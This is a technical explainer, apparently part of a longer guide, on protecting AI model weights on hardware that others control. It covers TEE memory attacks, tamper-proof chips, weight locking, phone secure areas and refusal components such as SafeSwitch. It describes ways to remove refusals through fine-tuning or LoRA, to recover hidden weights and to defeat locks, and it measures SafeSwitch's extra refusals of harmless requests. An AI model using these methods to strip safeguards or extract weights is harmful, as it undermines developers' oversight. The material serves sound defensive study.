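Neither Intel nor AMD plans to repair the chips already in use. Intel replied to the DDR4 attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand someone with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It repeated this position for DDR5 in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists three recent generations of its server processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

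The makers broke no promise, as Intel had published its exclusion of physical attacks in 2021. But suppliers now sell confidential-computing machines for use on the customer's own premises, where the customer may be the attacker. A developer who buys such a machine to protect weights from the customer should ask the supplier specifically about physical attacks, because a product with no entries in the CVE catalogue may still be vulnerable to them.

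After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a startup check for two addresses that lead to the same place in memory, and the chip's report records whether the check ran. Devices like Battering RAM are designed to get past such checks by working normally until the machine has started.

### Repairing the encryption

Some Intel server processors have an optional mode that stores a short tag with each cache line, the small block in which a processor reads and writes memory. Intel (2026) describes how the processor computes the tag. In simplified form:

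$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_{k'}(c, a, o)$$

MAC is a checksum that nobody can compute without the key $k'$, and $o$ marks whether the line belongs to a protected virtual machine. If someone alters the line or moves it to another address, the tag no longer matches and the processor rejects the data. The tag is 28 bits long, so a random guess succeeds about once in 268 million tries. It takes up space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so the server is less able to recover from ordinary memory faults.

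Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It offers no obvious help against TEE.fail, because the tag doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts. The formula for the tag also includes nothing that changes with time, so an old memory line restored with its old tag would presumably still pass the check.

A fuller repair would add a value $n$ that changes with every write:

$$c = E_k(a, n, m)$$

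Repeated data would then look different each time. The processor would have to store and protect a value of $n$ for every line, and the resulting slowdown is part of the reason Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX. With this repair, users wouldn't have to trust anyone new, but they would need new processors, and Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for them as of 2026.

### Proving where the machine stands

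If a chip can't resist an attacker with physical access, a key server can at least check who has that access. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at the blockchain company Flashbots, designed a way to prove that a machine is in a known company's data centre. It uses a second security component, the TPM, which records what a machine loaded at startup and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own buildings. The key server receives one report from the processor and one from the TPM, and accepts the machine only if the measurements in the two agree. An attacker with a doctored server at home would fail the check because the cloud company hasn't certified that server's TPM. The prototype runs on Intel machines at Google Cloud. AMD's current chips don't record enough for the comparison.

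This approach requires trust in the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That seems reasonable for a hospital's records on a large cloud, but less so for the weights of a leading model, which a government might pressure the company to hand over. The TPM also has flaws of its own, although ordinary attestation is still in place if it fails.

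The Proof of Cloud Alliance avoids relying on one company by having several organisations keep a shared register that links individual chips to physical locations. According to Sakurai, to register a machine, members witness the installation in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags and vote on each addition. Users then have to trust the majority of the members.

Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, is much lighter. Every modern server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each machine it guards, and the key server checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the evidence. This works even against an attacker who has stolen a signing key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds in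 tests, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Both companies have similar schemes, but Intel's covers only its own chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud companies. Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, acknowledges that anyone relying on the certificate must trust the organisation's physical security and staff, and that the design gives no protection if either fails.

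This drawback rules out both repairs for the developer's second offer. The hospital could sign a certificate for its own server, which might reassure a partner clinic, but the developer would learn nothing useful from it because the hospital is the party it is worried about. A hosting company could guard the server instead, but then the patient records would have to leave the premises, which the hospital can't allow.

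### A sealed chip with its own guard

If a machine resisted tampering by its own custodian, the records could stay where they are. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such hardware, called FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They are mainly concerned with rival states, which might agree to limit dangerous AI if they could check each other's data centres without seeing each other's secrets.

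One proposed design seals each AI chip in an enclosure with all its memory, so nobody can reach the wires that TEE.fail and Battering RAM tapped. Next to the chip sits a guarantee processor, a smaller, simpler computer with a published design. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a version in which everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect the traffic, encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. They estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's ordinary connector would take computation equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with 11 percent for all the traffic to its memory. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure avoids most of that 11 percent.

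A fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls detects intrusion. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a separate circuit then erases the chip's secret keys. Without them, the chip can no longer decrypt the developer's weights or sign reports. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine.

Erasing the keys protects secrets, but an intruder could still use the chip to compute without restrictions. The design therefore allows for an optional step that destroys the chip, for instance by releasing a surge from charged capacitors or by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary only if the chip has to enforce limits on future use. If inspectors just want to know whether someone has cheated, an enclosure that shows whether it has been opened is enough.

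The limits are rules in the guarantee processor's firmware. Depending on the version, the chip's owner alone could change them, or changes could require signatures from several states. The processor could also require a new signed update, say every three months, and block the chip until it gets one.

A TEE protects a model only if somebody can withhold its key. A rule in the chip would also apply to weights that the user already has in readable form, such as a stolen copy or a free download.

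### A worked rule: run only signed models

Suppose a regulator wants AI chips to run only models that it has approved. For each approved model $M$, it signs the hash of the weights:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(h(M))$$

When a user loads a model, the guarantee processor computes the hash of the incoming weights and checks it against the signature. If they match, it lets the work begin.

This rule would stop the attack that matters most for built-in refusal. An attacker could still fine-tune the refusals out of an approved model, but the chip wouldn't run the edited copy because its hash wouldn't match the approved model's. The rule would also block a model with a secretly planted trigger, if the trigger was planted after approval.

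A rule that checks only the original weights is easy to get around with LoRA, which leaves them unchanged. The rule therefore has to cover every matrix used in the calculation and the program that combines them.

Recognising a model in the first place is harder for the guarantee processor. A chip running a model multiplies large tables of numbers, but so does a chip running a weather simulation, so someone could load an unsigned model and label it as scientific data. Petrie and Aarne discuss several remedies, such as requiring users to declare their calculations in advance so that the processor can check the declaration, or allowing access only through a restricted set of approved functions. The second remedy is probably the most reliable for this rule, but it would prevent researchers from writing their own low-level programs. Training also needs an exception, because a model in training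 changes at every step and nobody can sign it beforehand. An attacker could try to exploit that exception by disguising the use of an unsigned model as training.

Even a perfect tamper-proof chip would not prevent all harm. An approved model can still be jailbroken, and the chip can't detect how people use the answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses, where the calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

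The rule also has no effect on the millions of existing chips that lack a guarantee processor, and the developer's free download needs only one of them to run. Petrie and colleagues accept that their hardware could govern only the most computing-intensive systems. They see one way to extend its reach, which is to prevent models trained on such chips from ever leaving them in readable form. A developer who accepted that condition could not offer a free download.

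### The dispute over control built into chips

For the developer, the main attraction of such chips is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a larger version of the hospital's case. A customer or a foreign government runs the model privately on its own premises, and the developer knows that nobody there can copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Customers also benefit, since the chips' rules can prevent the developer from withdrawing the model later. States could use the chips to confirm to each other a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without revealing the exact figure or the method. Automatic rules might also restrain groups that don't fear punishment.

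One objection is that the protection adds new ways for the machine to fail. A sealed unit is hard to service. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release heat while still keeping probes out. A false alarm would erase the keys and stop the service, and the destructive option would also ruin the chip. A hostile guarantee processor could sabotage the machine it is supposed to guard. Petrie and Aarne answer that a unit can contain spare chips, and that three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could check one another and follow the majority. The alarm circuit would be separate, with no way to trigger it remotely. These measures reduce the risk but make the machine more complicated. Erasing the keys is enough to protect the weights from the hospital in the example, so the developer can leave out the destructive option and avoid the worst outcome, a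 ruined chip.

Remote control is a more serious objection. Whoever signs a chip's updates can change what it is allowed to do, and can shut it down by withholding updates if it needs one every three months. A government could use this against a foreign rival or its own critics, and a manufacturer could use it to extract fees. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse". They propose publishing the whole design for inspection and requiring several major states to approve each rule. They also point out that a chip that verifies claims but enforces nothing gives governments no new power to coerce.

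Requiring several signatures makes it hard for one state to abuse the system, but does little to protect a hospital or small country that all the signing states are willing to overrule. The separate alarm circuit doesn't help either, since the shutdown would come through the ordinary update process. A chip that only verifies avoids most of the problem but can't enforce the rule about signed models. Buyers therefore need to know who holds the update keys and what happens when an update doesn't arrive. If the hospital can't get clear answers, it has good reason to refuse the machine.

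Critics can also say that the technology will arrive too late or never be strong enough. As of April 2025, the prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measured a chip's power use, which is far from a sealed chip that enforces rules. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the guard built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work on them, to displace older ones in leading AI work. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the earliest date would have been around the end of 2028. Petrie and colleagues also expected US export rules to create demand. The rules of January 2025 set strict security conditions for data centres that run leading American models in many countries, but the next administration withdrew them that May.

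One proposal is for operators to start by fitting a modified network card to existing servers, using the confidential computing features that GPUs already have, and protecting the racks with locks, seals and cameras. This could be ready much sooner than tamper-proof chips, and it would make tampering with hundreds of machines hard to hide. It adds less for a single server in a hospital basement, because the versions of these protections that run in firmware and software depend on hardware that an attacker with an interposer can already defeat.

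Whether the enclosure holds depends on who is attacking it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that guards cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to enforce treaties between states. The hospital's administrators have far fewer resources, so an enclosure of that quality might well stop them. Its makers would first have to adapt it to a chip that gives off as much heat as a small electric heater.

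## Shipping a model to a machine someone else owns

The hospital's server may be too old for confidential computing, and the phones in the developer's third offer have no data-centre GPU. Developers can still protect the weights on these machines in several ways. The weakest methods keep the weights secret only until the model starts. The strongest keeps them secret during the calculation too, but it is far too slow for a model with 70 billion weights.

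### Encrypting the file

Many developers publish language models in Safetensors, a file format from the company Hugging Face. Each file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of every matrix, and a body that holds the numbers. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added encryption to this format. It encrypts each matrix with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with one master key. The header stays readable so that existing programs can still find each matrix, and the developer signs it so that any change to it can be detected.

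The header also contains rules about who may open the file. To load the model, a program on the hospital's server checks the signature and a set of local rules. It then sends the header to a key server, along with evidence about the machine, such as a device identifier or an attestation report. The key server checks a second set of rules and returns the master key if the machine satisfies them. Only the key server's rules bind the hospital, because the hospital's administrators can replace the loading program and skip the local check.

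Encryption slows loading but not much else. With the serving program vLLM, an encrypted 32-billion-parameter model took 112 seconds to load, compared with 8 from an ordinary file, and then produced 42.9 tokens a second, compared with 43.1. Most of the delay came from copying data inside the software. Decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds spent on one 300-megabyte matrix. If loading time keeps growing with size, the developer's model would take about four minutes to load.

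A program that loads a CryptoTensors model decrypts each matrix into ordinary memory and keeps the readable copy there, so an administrator can copy the whole model out of memory. This may not require special tools. CryptoTensors encrypts a model on saving only if told to, so an authorised user could load the developer's model, save it as an ordinary Safetensors file and fine-tune it like any open-weight model. The encryption protects the weights from someone who intercepts the download or steals the disk, but not from the customer who received the key. Zhu and colleagues claim protection only against an attacker who has the file but no keys.

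Phone apps often have the same weakness. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which most apps left their models unprotected and the others encrypted only the files. A hospital with suitable hardware can avoid the problem if the developer's key server requires attestation from a TEE. CryptoTensors is then just the packaging for the confidential inference described earlier.

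### Locking the weights with a key

A key-locked model loads and runs without its key, but its answers are useless. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, scramble every weight. From one master key, their scheme generates a separate key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$ and computes

$$w_i' = S[\,w_i \oplus k_i\,]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means flipping the bits of $w_i$ wherever $k_i$ has a 1, and $S$ is a fixed scrambling table from the AES cipher. Anyone with the master key can reverse both steps.

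Deep-Lock unlocks the weights for each query, so a readable model doesn't stay in memory between queries. The machine's owner could still pause the program during a query to read the weights, or steal the master key, which Alam and Mukhopadhyay assume is safe in a security chip. They tested three image classifiers. With a wrong key, these did no better than random guessing, even after retraining on 10 percent of the original data. But unlocking slowed the largest classifier the most, and it had only 1.25 million weights, compared with 70 billion in the developer's model.

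It is cheaper to hide only the weights that matter most. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, do this with a scheme called AdaLoc. A neuron is the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output. For each neuron, AdaLoc adds up the absolute values of its weights, then selects the 5 percent of neurons in each layer with the highest totals. In the file that the developer ships, it sets the selected weights to zero:

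$$\theta_i^{\text{locked}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in S \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight at position $i$, and $S$ now stands for the set of selected positions. The key is a list of those positions with their original values:

$$\kappa = \{(i, \theta_i) : i \in S\}$$

The program unlocks the model by writing the values back. The positions don't need to be secret, because anyone can see where the zeros are. For the developer's model, the values alone would fill about 7 gigabytes, compared with 32 bytes for an ordinary encryption key.

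Without the key, accuracy dropped from 81.4 to 1.2 percent for an image classifier with 100 categories and from 87.2 to 25.3 percent for a news classifier with four, both close to guessing. Removing such a small share of the weights can do so much damage because the loss compounds from layer to layer. For a simplified network, Wang, Ma and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much the output can vary. Removing a share $\alpha$ of the weights in each of $L$ layers multiplies that limit by at most about $(1-\alpha)^L$. For 5 percent and 80 layers, this factor is 0.017, so the output hardly varies any more.

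### How new training reopens a locked model

Customers often want to fine-tune a model on their own data, and with many locks this restores full use of the model without the key. Fine-tuning reduces a model's errors, whether they come from an unfamiliar task or a missing key. Most of a locked network is intact, so training can find new weights that compensate for the damage.

Wang, Ma and colleagues showed this with three older locks. AdvParams adds carefully chosen errors to some weights, NNSplitter holds back a small secret block, and CoreLocker disables influential channels. They locked a classifier for handwritten digits, then fine-tuned the locked version on three other sets of images. The table gives its accuracy afterwards without the key, and its accuracy with the key in brackets.

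| Lock | Clothing, 10 categories | Objects, 10 categories | Objects, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.2% (93.1%) | 91.8% (94.3%) | 87.0% (87.4%) |
| NNSplitter | 90.3% (93.1%) | 93.4% (94.3%) | 86.2% (87.4%) |
| CoreLocker | 81.7% (93.1%) | 80.1% (94.3%) | 76.3% (87.4%) |
| AdaLoc | 10.0% (92.6%) | 10.0% (91.3%) | 1.0% (88.9%) |

AdaLoc avoids this by restricting authorised training to the weights in the key. The other 95 percent don't change, so training adds nothing about the new task to them and they remain useless on their own. After an update, the developer only has to send customers a new key. AdaLoc is less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks. When Wang, Ma and colleagues adapted three language models to classify tweets by sentiment, it scored between 1.6 and 8.3 percentage points lower.

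The last row of the table makes the protection look stronger than it is, because it describes a model whose updates followed AdaLoc's rule, while an attacker can train all the weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this separately, giving the attacker up to 20 percent of the relevant training data. The attacker recovered at most 28.3, 26.6 and 6.1 percent accuracy on the same three image sets, which is well above guessing but far below the model's accuracy in normal use.

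The lock probably wouldn't hold as well on the developer's model. Wang, Ma and colleagues didn't test any model that generates text, and they warn that ability may be more spread out in such models. An attacker may struggle to find labelled pictures for retraining an image classifier, but can find plenty of text online for retraining a language model. If the developer built its model from a public one, the attacker can also replace the zeros with the public model's weights, which are probably close to the originals. AdaLoc gives an attacker without the key 95 percent of the weights, whereas an encrypted file would hide them all.

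Once a customer has the key, the complete weights are in memory again. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore want the secret values to stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They estimate that a program on a typical phone can use about 10 megabytes of secure memory. For a phone model with 8 billion weights at one byte each, AdaLoc's secret values would need 400 megabytes.

A newer scheme gives each customer a separate credential. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) alters the calculation at chosen points $j$, so that the model works only if a later step multiplies by a correction $1/\alpha_j$. The scheme splits that correction into two factors:

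$$\frac{1}{\alpha_j} = r_{\text{emb},j} \cdot r_{\text{key},j}$$

The model contains the first factor, and the customer's credential supplies the second. Even in the stricter version, an attacker has to recover only one number for each feature in a layer's output. These numbers look much easier to relearn by training than AdaLoc's billions of missing values.

### Tying the model to a type of chip

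Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, use properties of the hardware in place of a stored key. Their soft locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip. Some chips, for example, have circuits that speed up matrices containing many zeros. The developer can train a model to work well only in such a form, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(p_1) + \lambda\,(\epsilon - \ell(p_2))^2$$

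where $\ell(p)$ is the model's error after a share $p$ of its weights has become zero. The first term keeps the error low at the approved share $p_1$. The second pushes the error at another share, $p_2$, towards a high target $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. A chip without the special circuits can still run the approved form, but more slowly. Clifford and colleagues estimate that removing a soft lock costs about as much as fine-tuning the model.

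Hard locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from the chip's own behaviour. One such lock counts the clock cycles a GPU needs for a long series of additions. The count is 4b059 in hexadecimal on NVIDIA's A100, and 4b85a on both the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000. The authorised chip repeats the measurement and decrypts the weights as it runs the model.

A five-digit hexadecimal number has only about a million possible values, so an attacker can try them all. They can also get the number by running the measurement on any A100 or looking it up in the published paper. Clifford and colleagues suggest combining several measurements to make guessing harder. Their strongest version uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory cells, which provide enough unpredictable data for a normal encryption key.

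Even this version does little to restrict the owner of an approved device, who can read the weights once the chip has decrypted them. Clifford and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access to the authorised hardware, and acknowledge that none of their methods provides security on its own. Hardware locks are more useful for preventing mistakes, such as running a diagnostic model on an MRI machine other than the one its makers calibrated it for.

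### Using a phone's secure area

Many phones have processors with TrustZone, a feature from the chip designer Arm. It divides the phone into a normal part, which runs the operating system and apps, and a small secure part whose memory the normal part can't read. Even an owner who takes full control of the operating system can't read that memory.

Language models run slowly in the secure part of a phone, where programs can normally use only the ordinary processor. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on that processor and measured 164 seconds just to process a 512-token prompt. The phone's AI accelerator was 12.5 times as fast, but it belonged to the normal, non-secure part.

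Researchers therefore tried keeping a few secret layers or values in the secure part and running the rest outside on the accelerator. Some of these designs scramble the weights outside and correct the results inside, which adds work and often prevents the compression that phones need. Wang, Shi and colleagues also report that attackers can use public pretrained models to defeat the scrambling. TEESlice instead trains the model so that the outside part reveals as little as possible, but this requires changing the model and leaves some weights exposed.

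The owner can also edit the part of the model outside the secure part. If that includes the last layers, the owner can train a LoRA correction on them to weaken the refusals, using the activations the secure part sends out. This doesn't require knowing the secret layers.

Wang, Shi and colleagues put the entire model in the secure part of the phone. Their system, TZ-LLM, takes memory from the normal part only when someone uses the model, since 8 gigabytes is a lot to reserve permanently on a phone. Because the model uses its weights in a predictable order, TZ-LLM can load and decrypt later layers while computing earlier ones. The accelerator switches between the two parts. On the secure side, a program of about 1,000 lines controls it. Moving the full control software there would have added 60,000 lines in which an attacker might find a flaw.

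In tests on a small development board, the protected version took 5 to 28 percent longer on average to produce its first word than an unprotected one, depending on the model and task. Text generation was 1 to 5 percent slower. These delays are modest, given that they keep the owner's software from accessing any of the weights. As with the hospital's TEE, the owner can't remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as long as the approved program doesn't accept outside corrections.

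TZ-LLM does not protect against physical attacks, because TrustZone doesn't require encrypted memory. It also doesn't address side-channel attacks. These gaps matter more for phones than for the hospital, because any phone owner with laboratory skills could leak the model. The developer should therefore rely on secure phones only to delay a leak and keep out casual attackers, and shouldn't put a model on them that would be dangerous if it became public.

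### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer can also keep part of the model on its own server. The phone runs some of the layers and sends the activations to the server, which runs the rest and returns the result. The phone's owner never receives the weights on the server, and the developer can close the account of anyone who misuses the model.

The owner does see everything that goes into and comes out of the hidden part, though. Suppose it consists of one matrix $W$, which turns an input list $x$ of 8,192 numbers into $y = Wx$. The owner collects 8,192 independent inputs as the columns of a table $X$, puts the replies in a table $Y$, and calculates

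$$W = YX^{-1}$$

The machine's owner can recover a single hidden matrix, up to rounding errors, from enough of its inputs and matching outputs. One long prompt could supply all the inputs. Several hidden layers with nonlinear steps between them are harder to recover, but the owner can train a replacement for them on the same kind of input and output data. Training the replacement takes more queries as the developer hides more layers.

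*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a weakness in a system that splits the work of running a DNA sequence model between a server and the user's computer. The user's computer does part of the computation between segments of the model, so a determined user can recover each segment's weights by ordinary regression, which is easier than reconstructing the whole model at once. According to the paper, keeping the weights on the server may discourage casual copying, but it doesn't stop such a user.

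Splitting the model also gives up much of the reason for running it locally. Each new token depends on the one before, so with a 50-millisecond network delay the phone can't produce more than 20 tokens a second, however fast the two machines are. The phone also can't use the model offline. The hospital would have to send activations off its premises, and these could reveal what is in the patient records.

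### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption, the slow method mentioned earlier, lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted. Whoever has the key can decrypt the result, which is the same as if the numbers had been readable, apart from small rounding errors in the versions that suit neural networks. In principle, the hospital could run the developer's model on its own server without having readable weights.

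Most research uses the method to hide the user's prompt rather than the model's weights. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes systems in which the user encrypts a prompt and a server computes the answer without decrypting it. The server's owner can usually read the weights. Such a system would protect the hospital's records on the developer's server, but in the second offer the developer is worried that the hospital will copy the weights.

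If the developer encrypted the weights instead, the model's answers would also be encrypted under the developer's key. The hospital would have to send each answer back for decryption, which would let the developer read it. The hospital could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each answer before sending it, but then the developer couldn't tell whether it was decrypting an answer or one of its own weights.

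Keeping the weights secret wouldn't prevent editing, either. Homomorphic encryption lets people add to encrypted numbers without knowing what they are, so the hospital's administrators could still raise the score of "Sure" or add a LoRA correction, as they could with careless serving software.

The method is too slow anyway. Zhu and colleagues report several minutes for one pass through a model with about 100 million parameters. Even at one minute per 100 million parameters, the developer's model would need nearly 12 hours for each token. The DNA model, with 12 layers, took 1.86 hours to process one encrypted input on a data-centre GPU, even with help from the user's computer. On these timings, the method is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and only where users can wait. *Cachemir* (2026) and *TurboFHE* (2026) apply encrypted computing to generative language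 models, with TurboFHE spreading the work across several GPUs, so the size limit may rise, but it would have to rise about a thousandfold to help the hospital.

### Open distribution under the owner's control

Some researchers want developers to keep lasting control over models that anyone can download freely. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) aims for models that are open for anyone to download and run, able to earn money for their owner, and "loyal", meaning that they enforce the owner's rules before answering.

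In their ideal version, the user computes a hash $h(x)$ of each prompt $x$ and sends it to the owner. If the owner agrees, it uses a secret key $k$ to produce a permission token:

$$p_x = \sigma(h(x), k)$$

The model gives good answers only when it receives a prompt with its matching token. This would let the owner charge for each use or cut off a customer. The owner couldn't judge whether a prompt is harmful, however, because a hash doesn't reveal what the prompt says. The user would have to give up some privacy to allow that check.

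A user who has the whole program can simply delete an ordinary check for the token. Cheng and colleagues want to mix the check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as training a new model. They prove that this is possible given indistinguishability obfuscation, a theoretical way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. They expect a full version of OML to take years of research.

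They also prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because such an attacker can reconstruct the model from the answers. Under simplified conditions, the number of answers needed to copy the model with error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many tokens it issues to each user.

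OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, is much less ambitious. It relies on fingerprinting, which trains the model to give unusual answers to certain secret prompts. An owner who suspects that a company is running the model without permission can send those prompts to the company's service and recognise the answers. The company can then lose money it deposited in advance. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because it punishes a violation afterwards rather than preventing it. This may be enough to collect fees from businesses that offer the model publicly, but the owner has no way to test a copy that someone runs privately with the refusals removed.

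## Building refusal into the network

Encryption and locks limit who can run a model, but authorized users can still ask it for harmful things, so developers also need the model to refuse. Most developers train the whole network to do this. Some researchers have instead added a separate component for refusal, such as a small detector that reads the activations or an extra output layer that makes words of refusal more likely.

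### How ordinary refusal training works

Refusal training begins with fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. For a request $x$ and a refusal made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token adds more to this sum when the model gives it a lower probability. "Sorry" adds 2.1 if it has a 12 percent chance of being the first word, but only 0.05 if it has a 95 percent chance. The developer also includes harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because otherwise the model would learn to refuse everything. In a second stage, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

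Both stages change weights that the model also uses for its other tasks. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which too much training of the second kind reduced performance by up to 45 percent on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. Models trained this way also refuse inconsistently. In Han and colleagues' tests, four models that their makers had already trained to behave safely still answered 58 to 81 percent of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test set. But its 45 categories include financial advice and promoting a religion, so many of those answers were hardly dangerous.

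### SafeSwitch: a detector and a second output layer

SafeSwitch, the system that Han and colleagues built, keeps the original weights and intervenes only when it predicts a harmful answer. A harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that goes along with it. In the later layers of the network, these two conditions showed up as nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so the researchers trained a separate detector for each. Each detector is a tiny network that reads the last layer's activations and returns a probability. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

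$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

Suppose someone asks the developer's model how to make a poison, and the detectors return 0.95 and 0.80. The product is 0.76. If the model was going to refuse anyway, the second detector might return 0.10, which lowers the product to 0.095, and SafeSwitch doesn't interfere with the model's own refusal.

The first detector works best before the model has written anything, because it assesses only the request. The second works better once the model has produced three trial tokens, which often show whether it is about to comply. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pair reached an F1 score above 90 percent, meaning it caught most unsafe answers and most of its alarms were correct. A single detector trained to predict unsafe answers directly scored at least four points lower.

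If $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is above 0.5, the program adds the refusal head $T_R$ to the ordinary output layer $T$. With $h$ for the list of numbers that leaves the last layer, the scores of the possible next tokens are

$$z = \begin{cases} (T + T_R)\,h & \text{if } p_{\text{unsafe}} > 0.5 \\ T\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To train $T_R$, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write refusals that explain their reasons, and adjusted only $T_R$ to make those refusals more likely.

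The next table shows the effect with invented scores, supposing that the program discards the trial tokens and starts the answer again.

| First word | Score from $T$ | Added by $T_R$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 5.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| "Sorry" | 3.0 | +3.0 | 6.0 |

Without the refusal head, "Sure" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "Sorry". With the head on, "Sorry" is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely as "Sure". After "Sorry", the model continues the refusal, and the head keeps raising the scores of words that fit a refusal.

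The refusal head needs one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. If the developer's model has 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192, the head has 1.05 billion numbers, about 1.5 percent of the model's 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 2.1 gigabytes. In the models that Han and colleagues tested, the share was about 6 percent, because the output layer makes up more of a small model. A LoRA-style head of rank 16 would need only about 2.2 million numbers for the developer's model, but Han and colleagues trained the full matrix. The detectors add fewer than a million numbers.

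The table below gives results for the four models before and after adding SafeSwitch. TrustLLM is a second set of harmful requests, and the last column covers harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered, TrustLLM | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 19.2% → 7.6% | 73.5% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 28.1% → 9.0% | 70.5% → 61.5% |
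| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 36.8% → 9.5% | 74.0% → 54.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 37.1% → 12.6% | 79.0% → 55.5% |

Han and colleagues claim a reduction of over 80 percent in harmful answers, which they achieved on SORRY-Bench, but on TrustLLM the reduction was 61 to 74 percent. They had also trained the refusal head on requests from both benchmarks. When they trained Llama's head on one benchmark and tested it on the other, harmful answers fell by only about half. That result is probably a better guide to how the head would handle new kinds of request.

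As the last column shows, the models refused another 9 to 24 percent of the harmless requests after SafeSwitch was added. The detector raised false alarms over "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and a question about bombing an enemy base in a video game. It also missed a request for an insult that came after a question about quantum computers and a programming exercise. Scores on trivia questions barely changed, but scores on open-ended tasks fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points. The refusals themselves improved, with the share that gave a reason rising from 33 to 70 percent on Llama.

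### SafeSpec: going back instead of refusing

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a safety detector to a common method for speeding up language models. In this method, a small draft model writes the next segment of the answer and the large model checks it, which takes less time than writing it. Because the large model already processes the segment, the detector can use its activations to check for safety with almost no extra computation.

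The safety head is a two-layer classifier added to a frozen model. It reads the last layer's activations at the end of each segment and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means safe. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it has about 33 million parameters, less than 0.05 percent of the total. It is much smaller than SafeSwitch's refusal head because it produces a single score and doesn't change the model's scores for possible next words.

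When the score falls below 0.4, the program deletes the segment and inserts a reminder to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to end with a refusal. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the program keeps the one with the highest safety score. If each alternative is safe with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of the 20 is safe is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{20}$$

Even with $p$ at only 0.1, this comes to 88 percent. The reminder is there to raise $p$.

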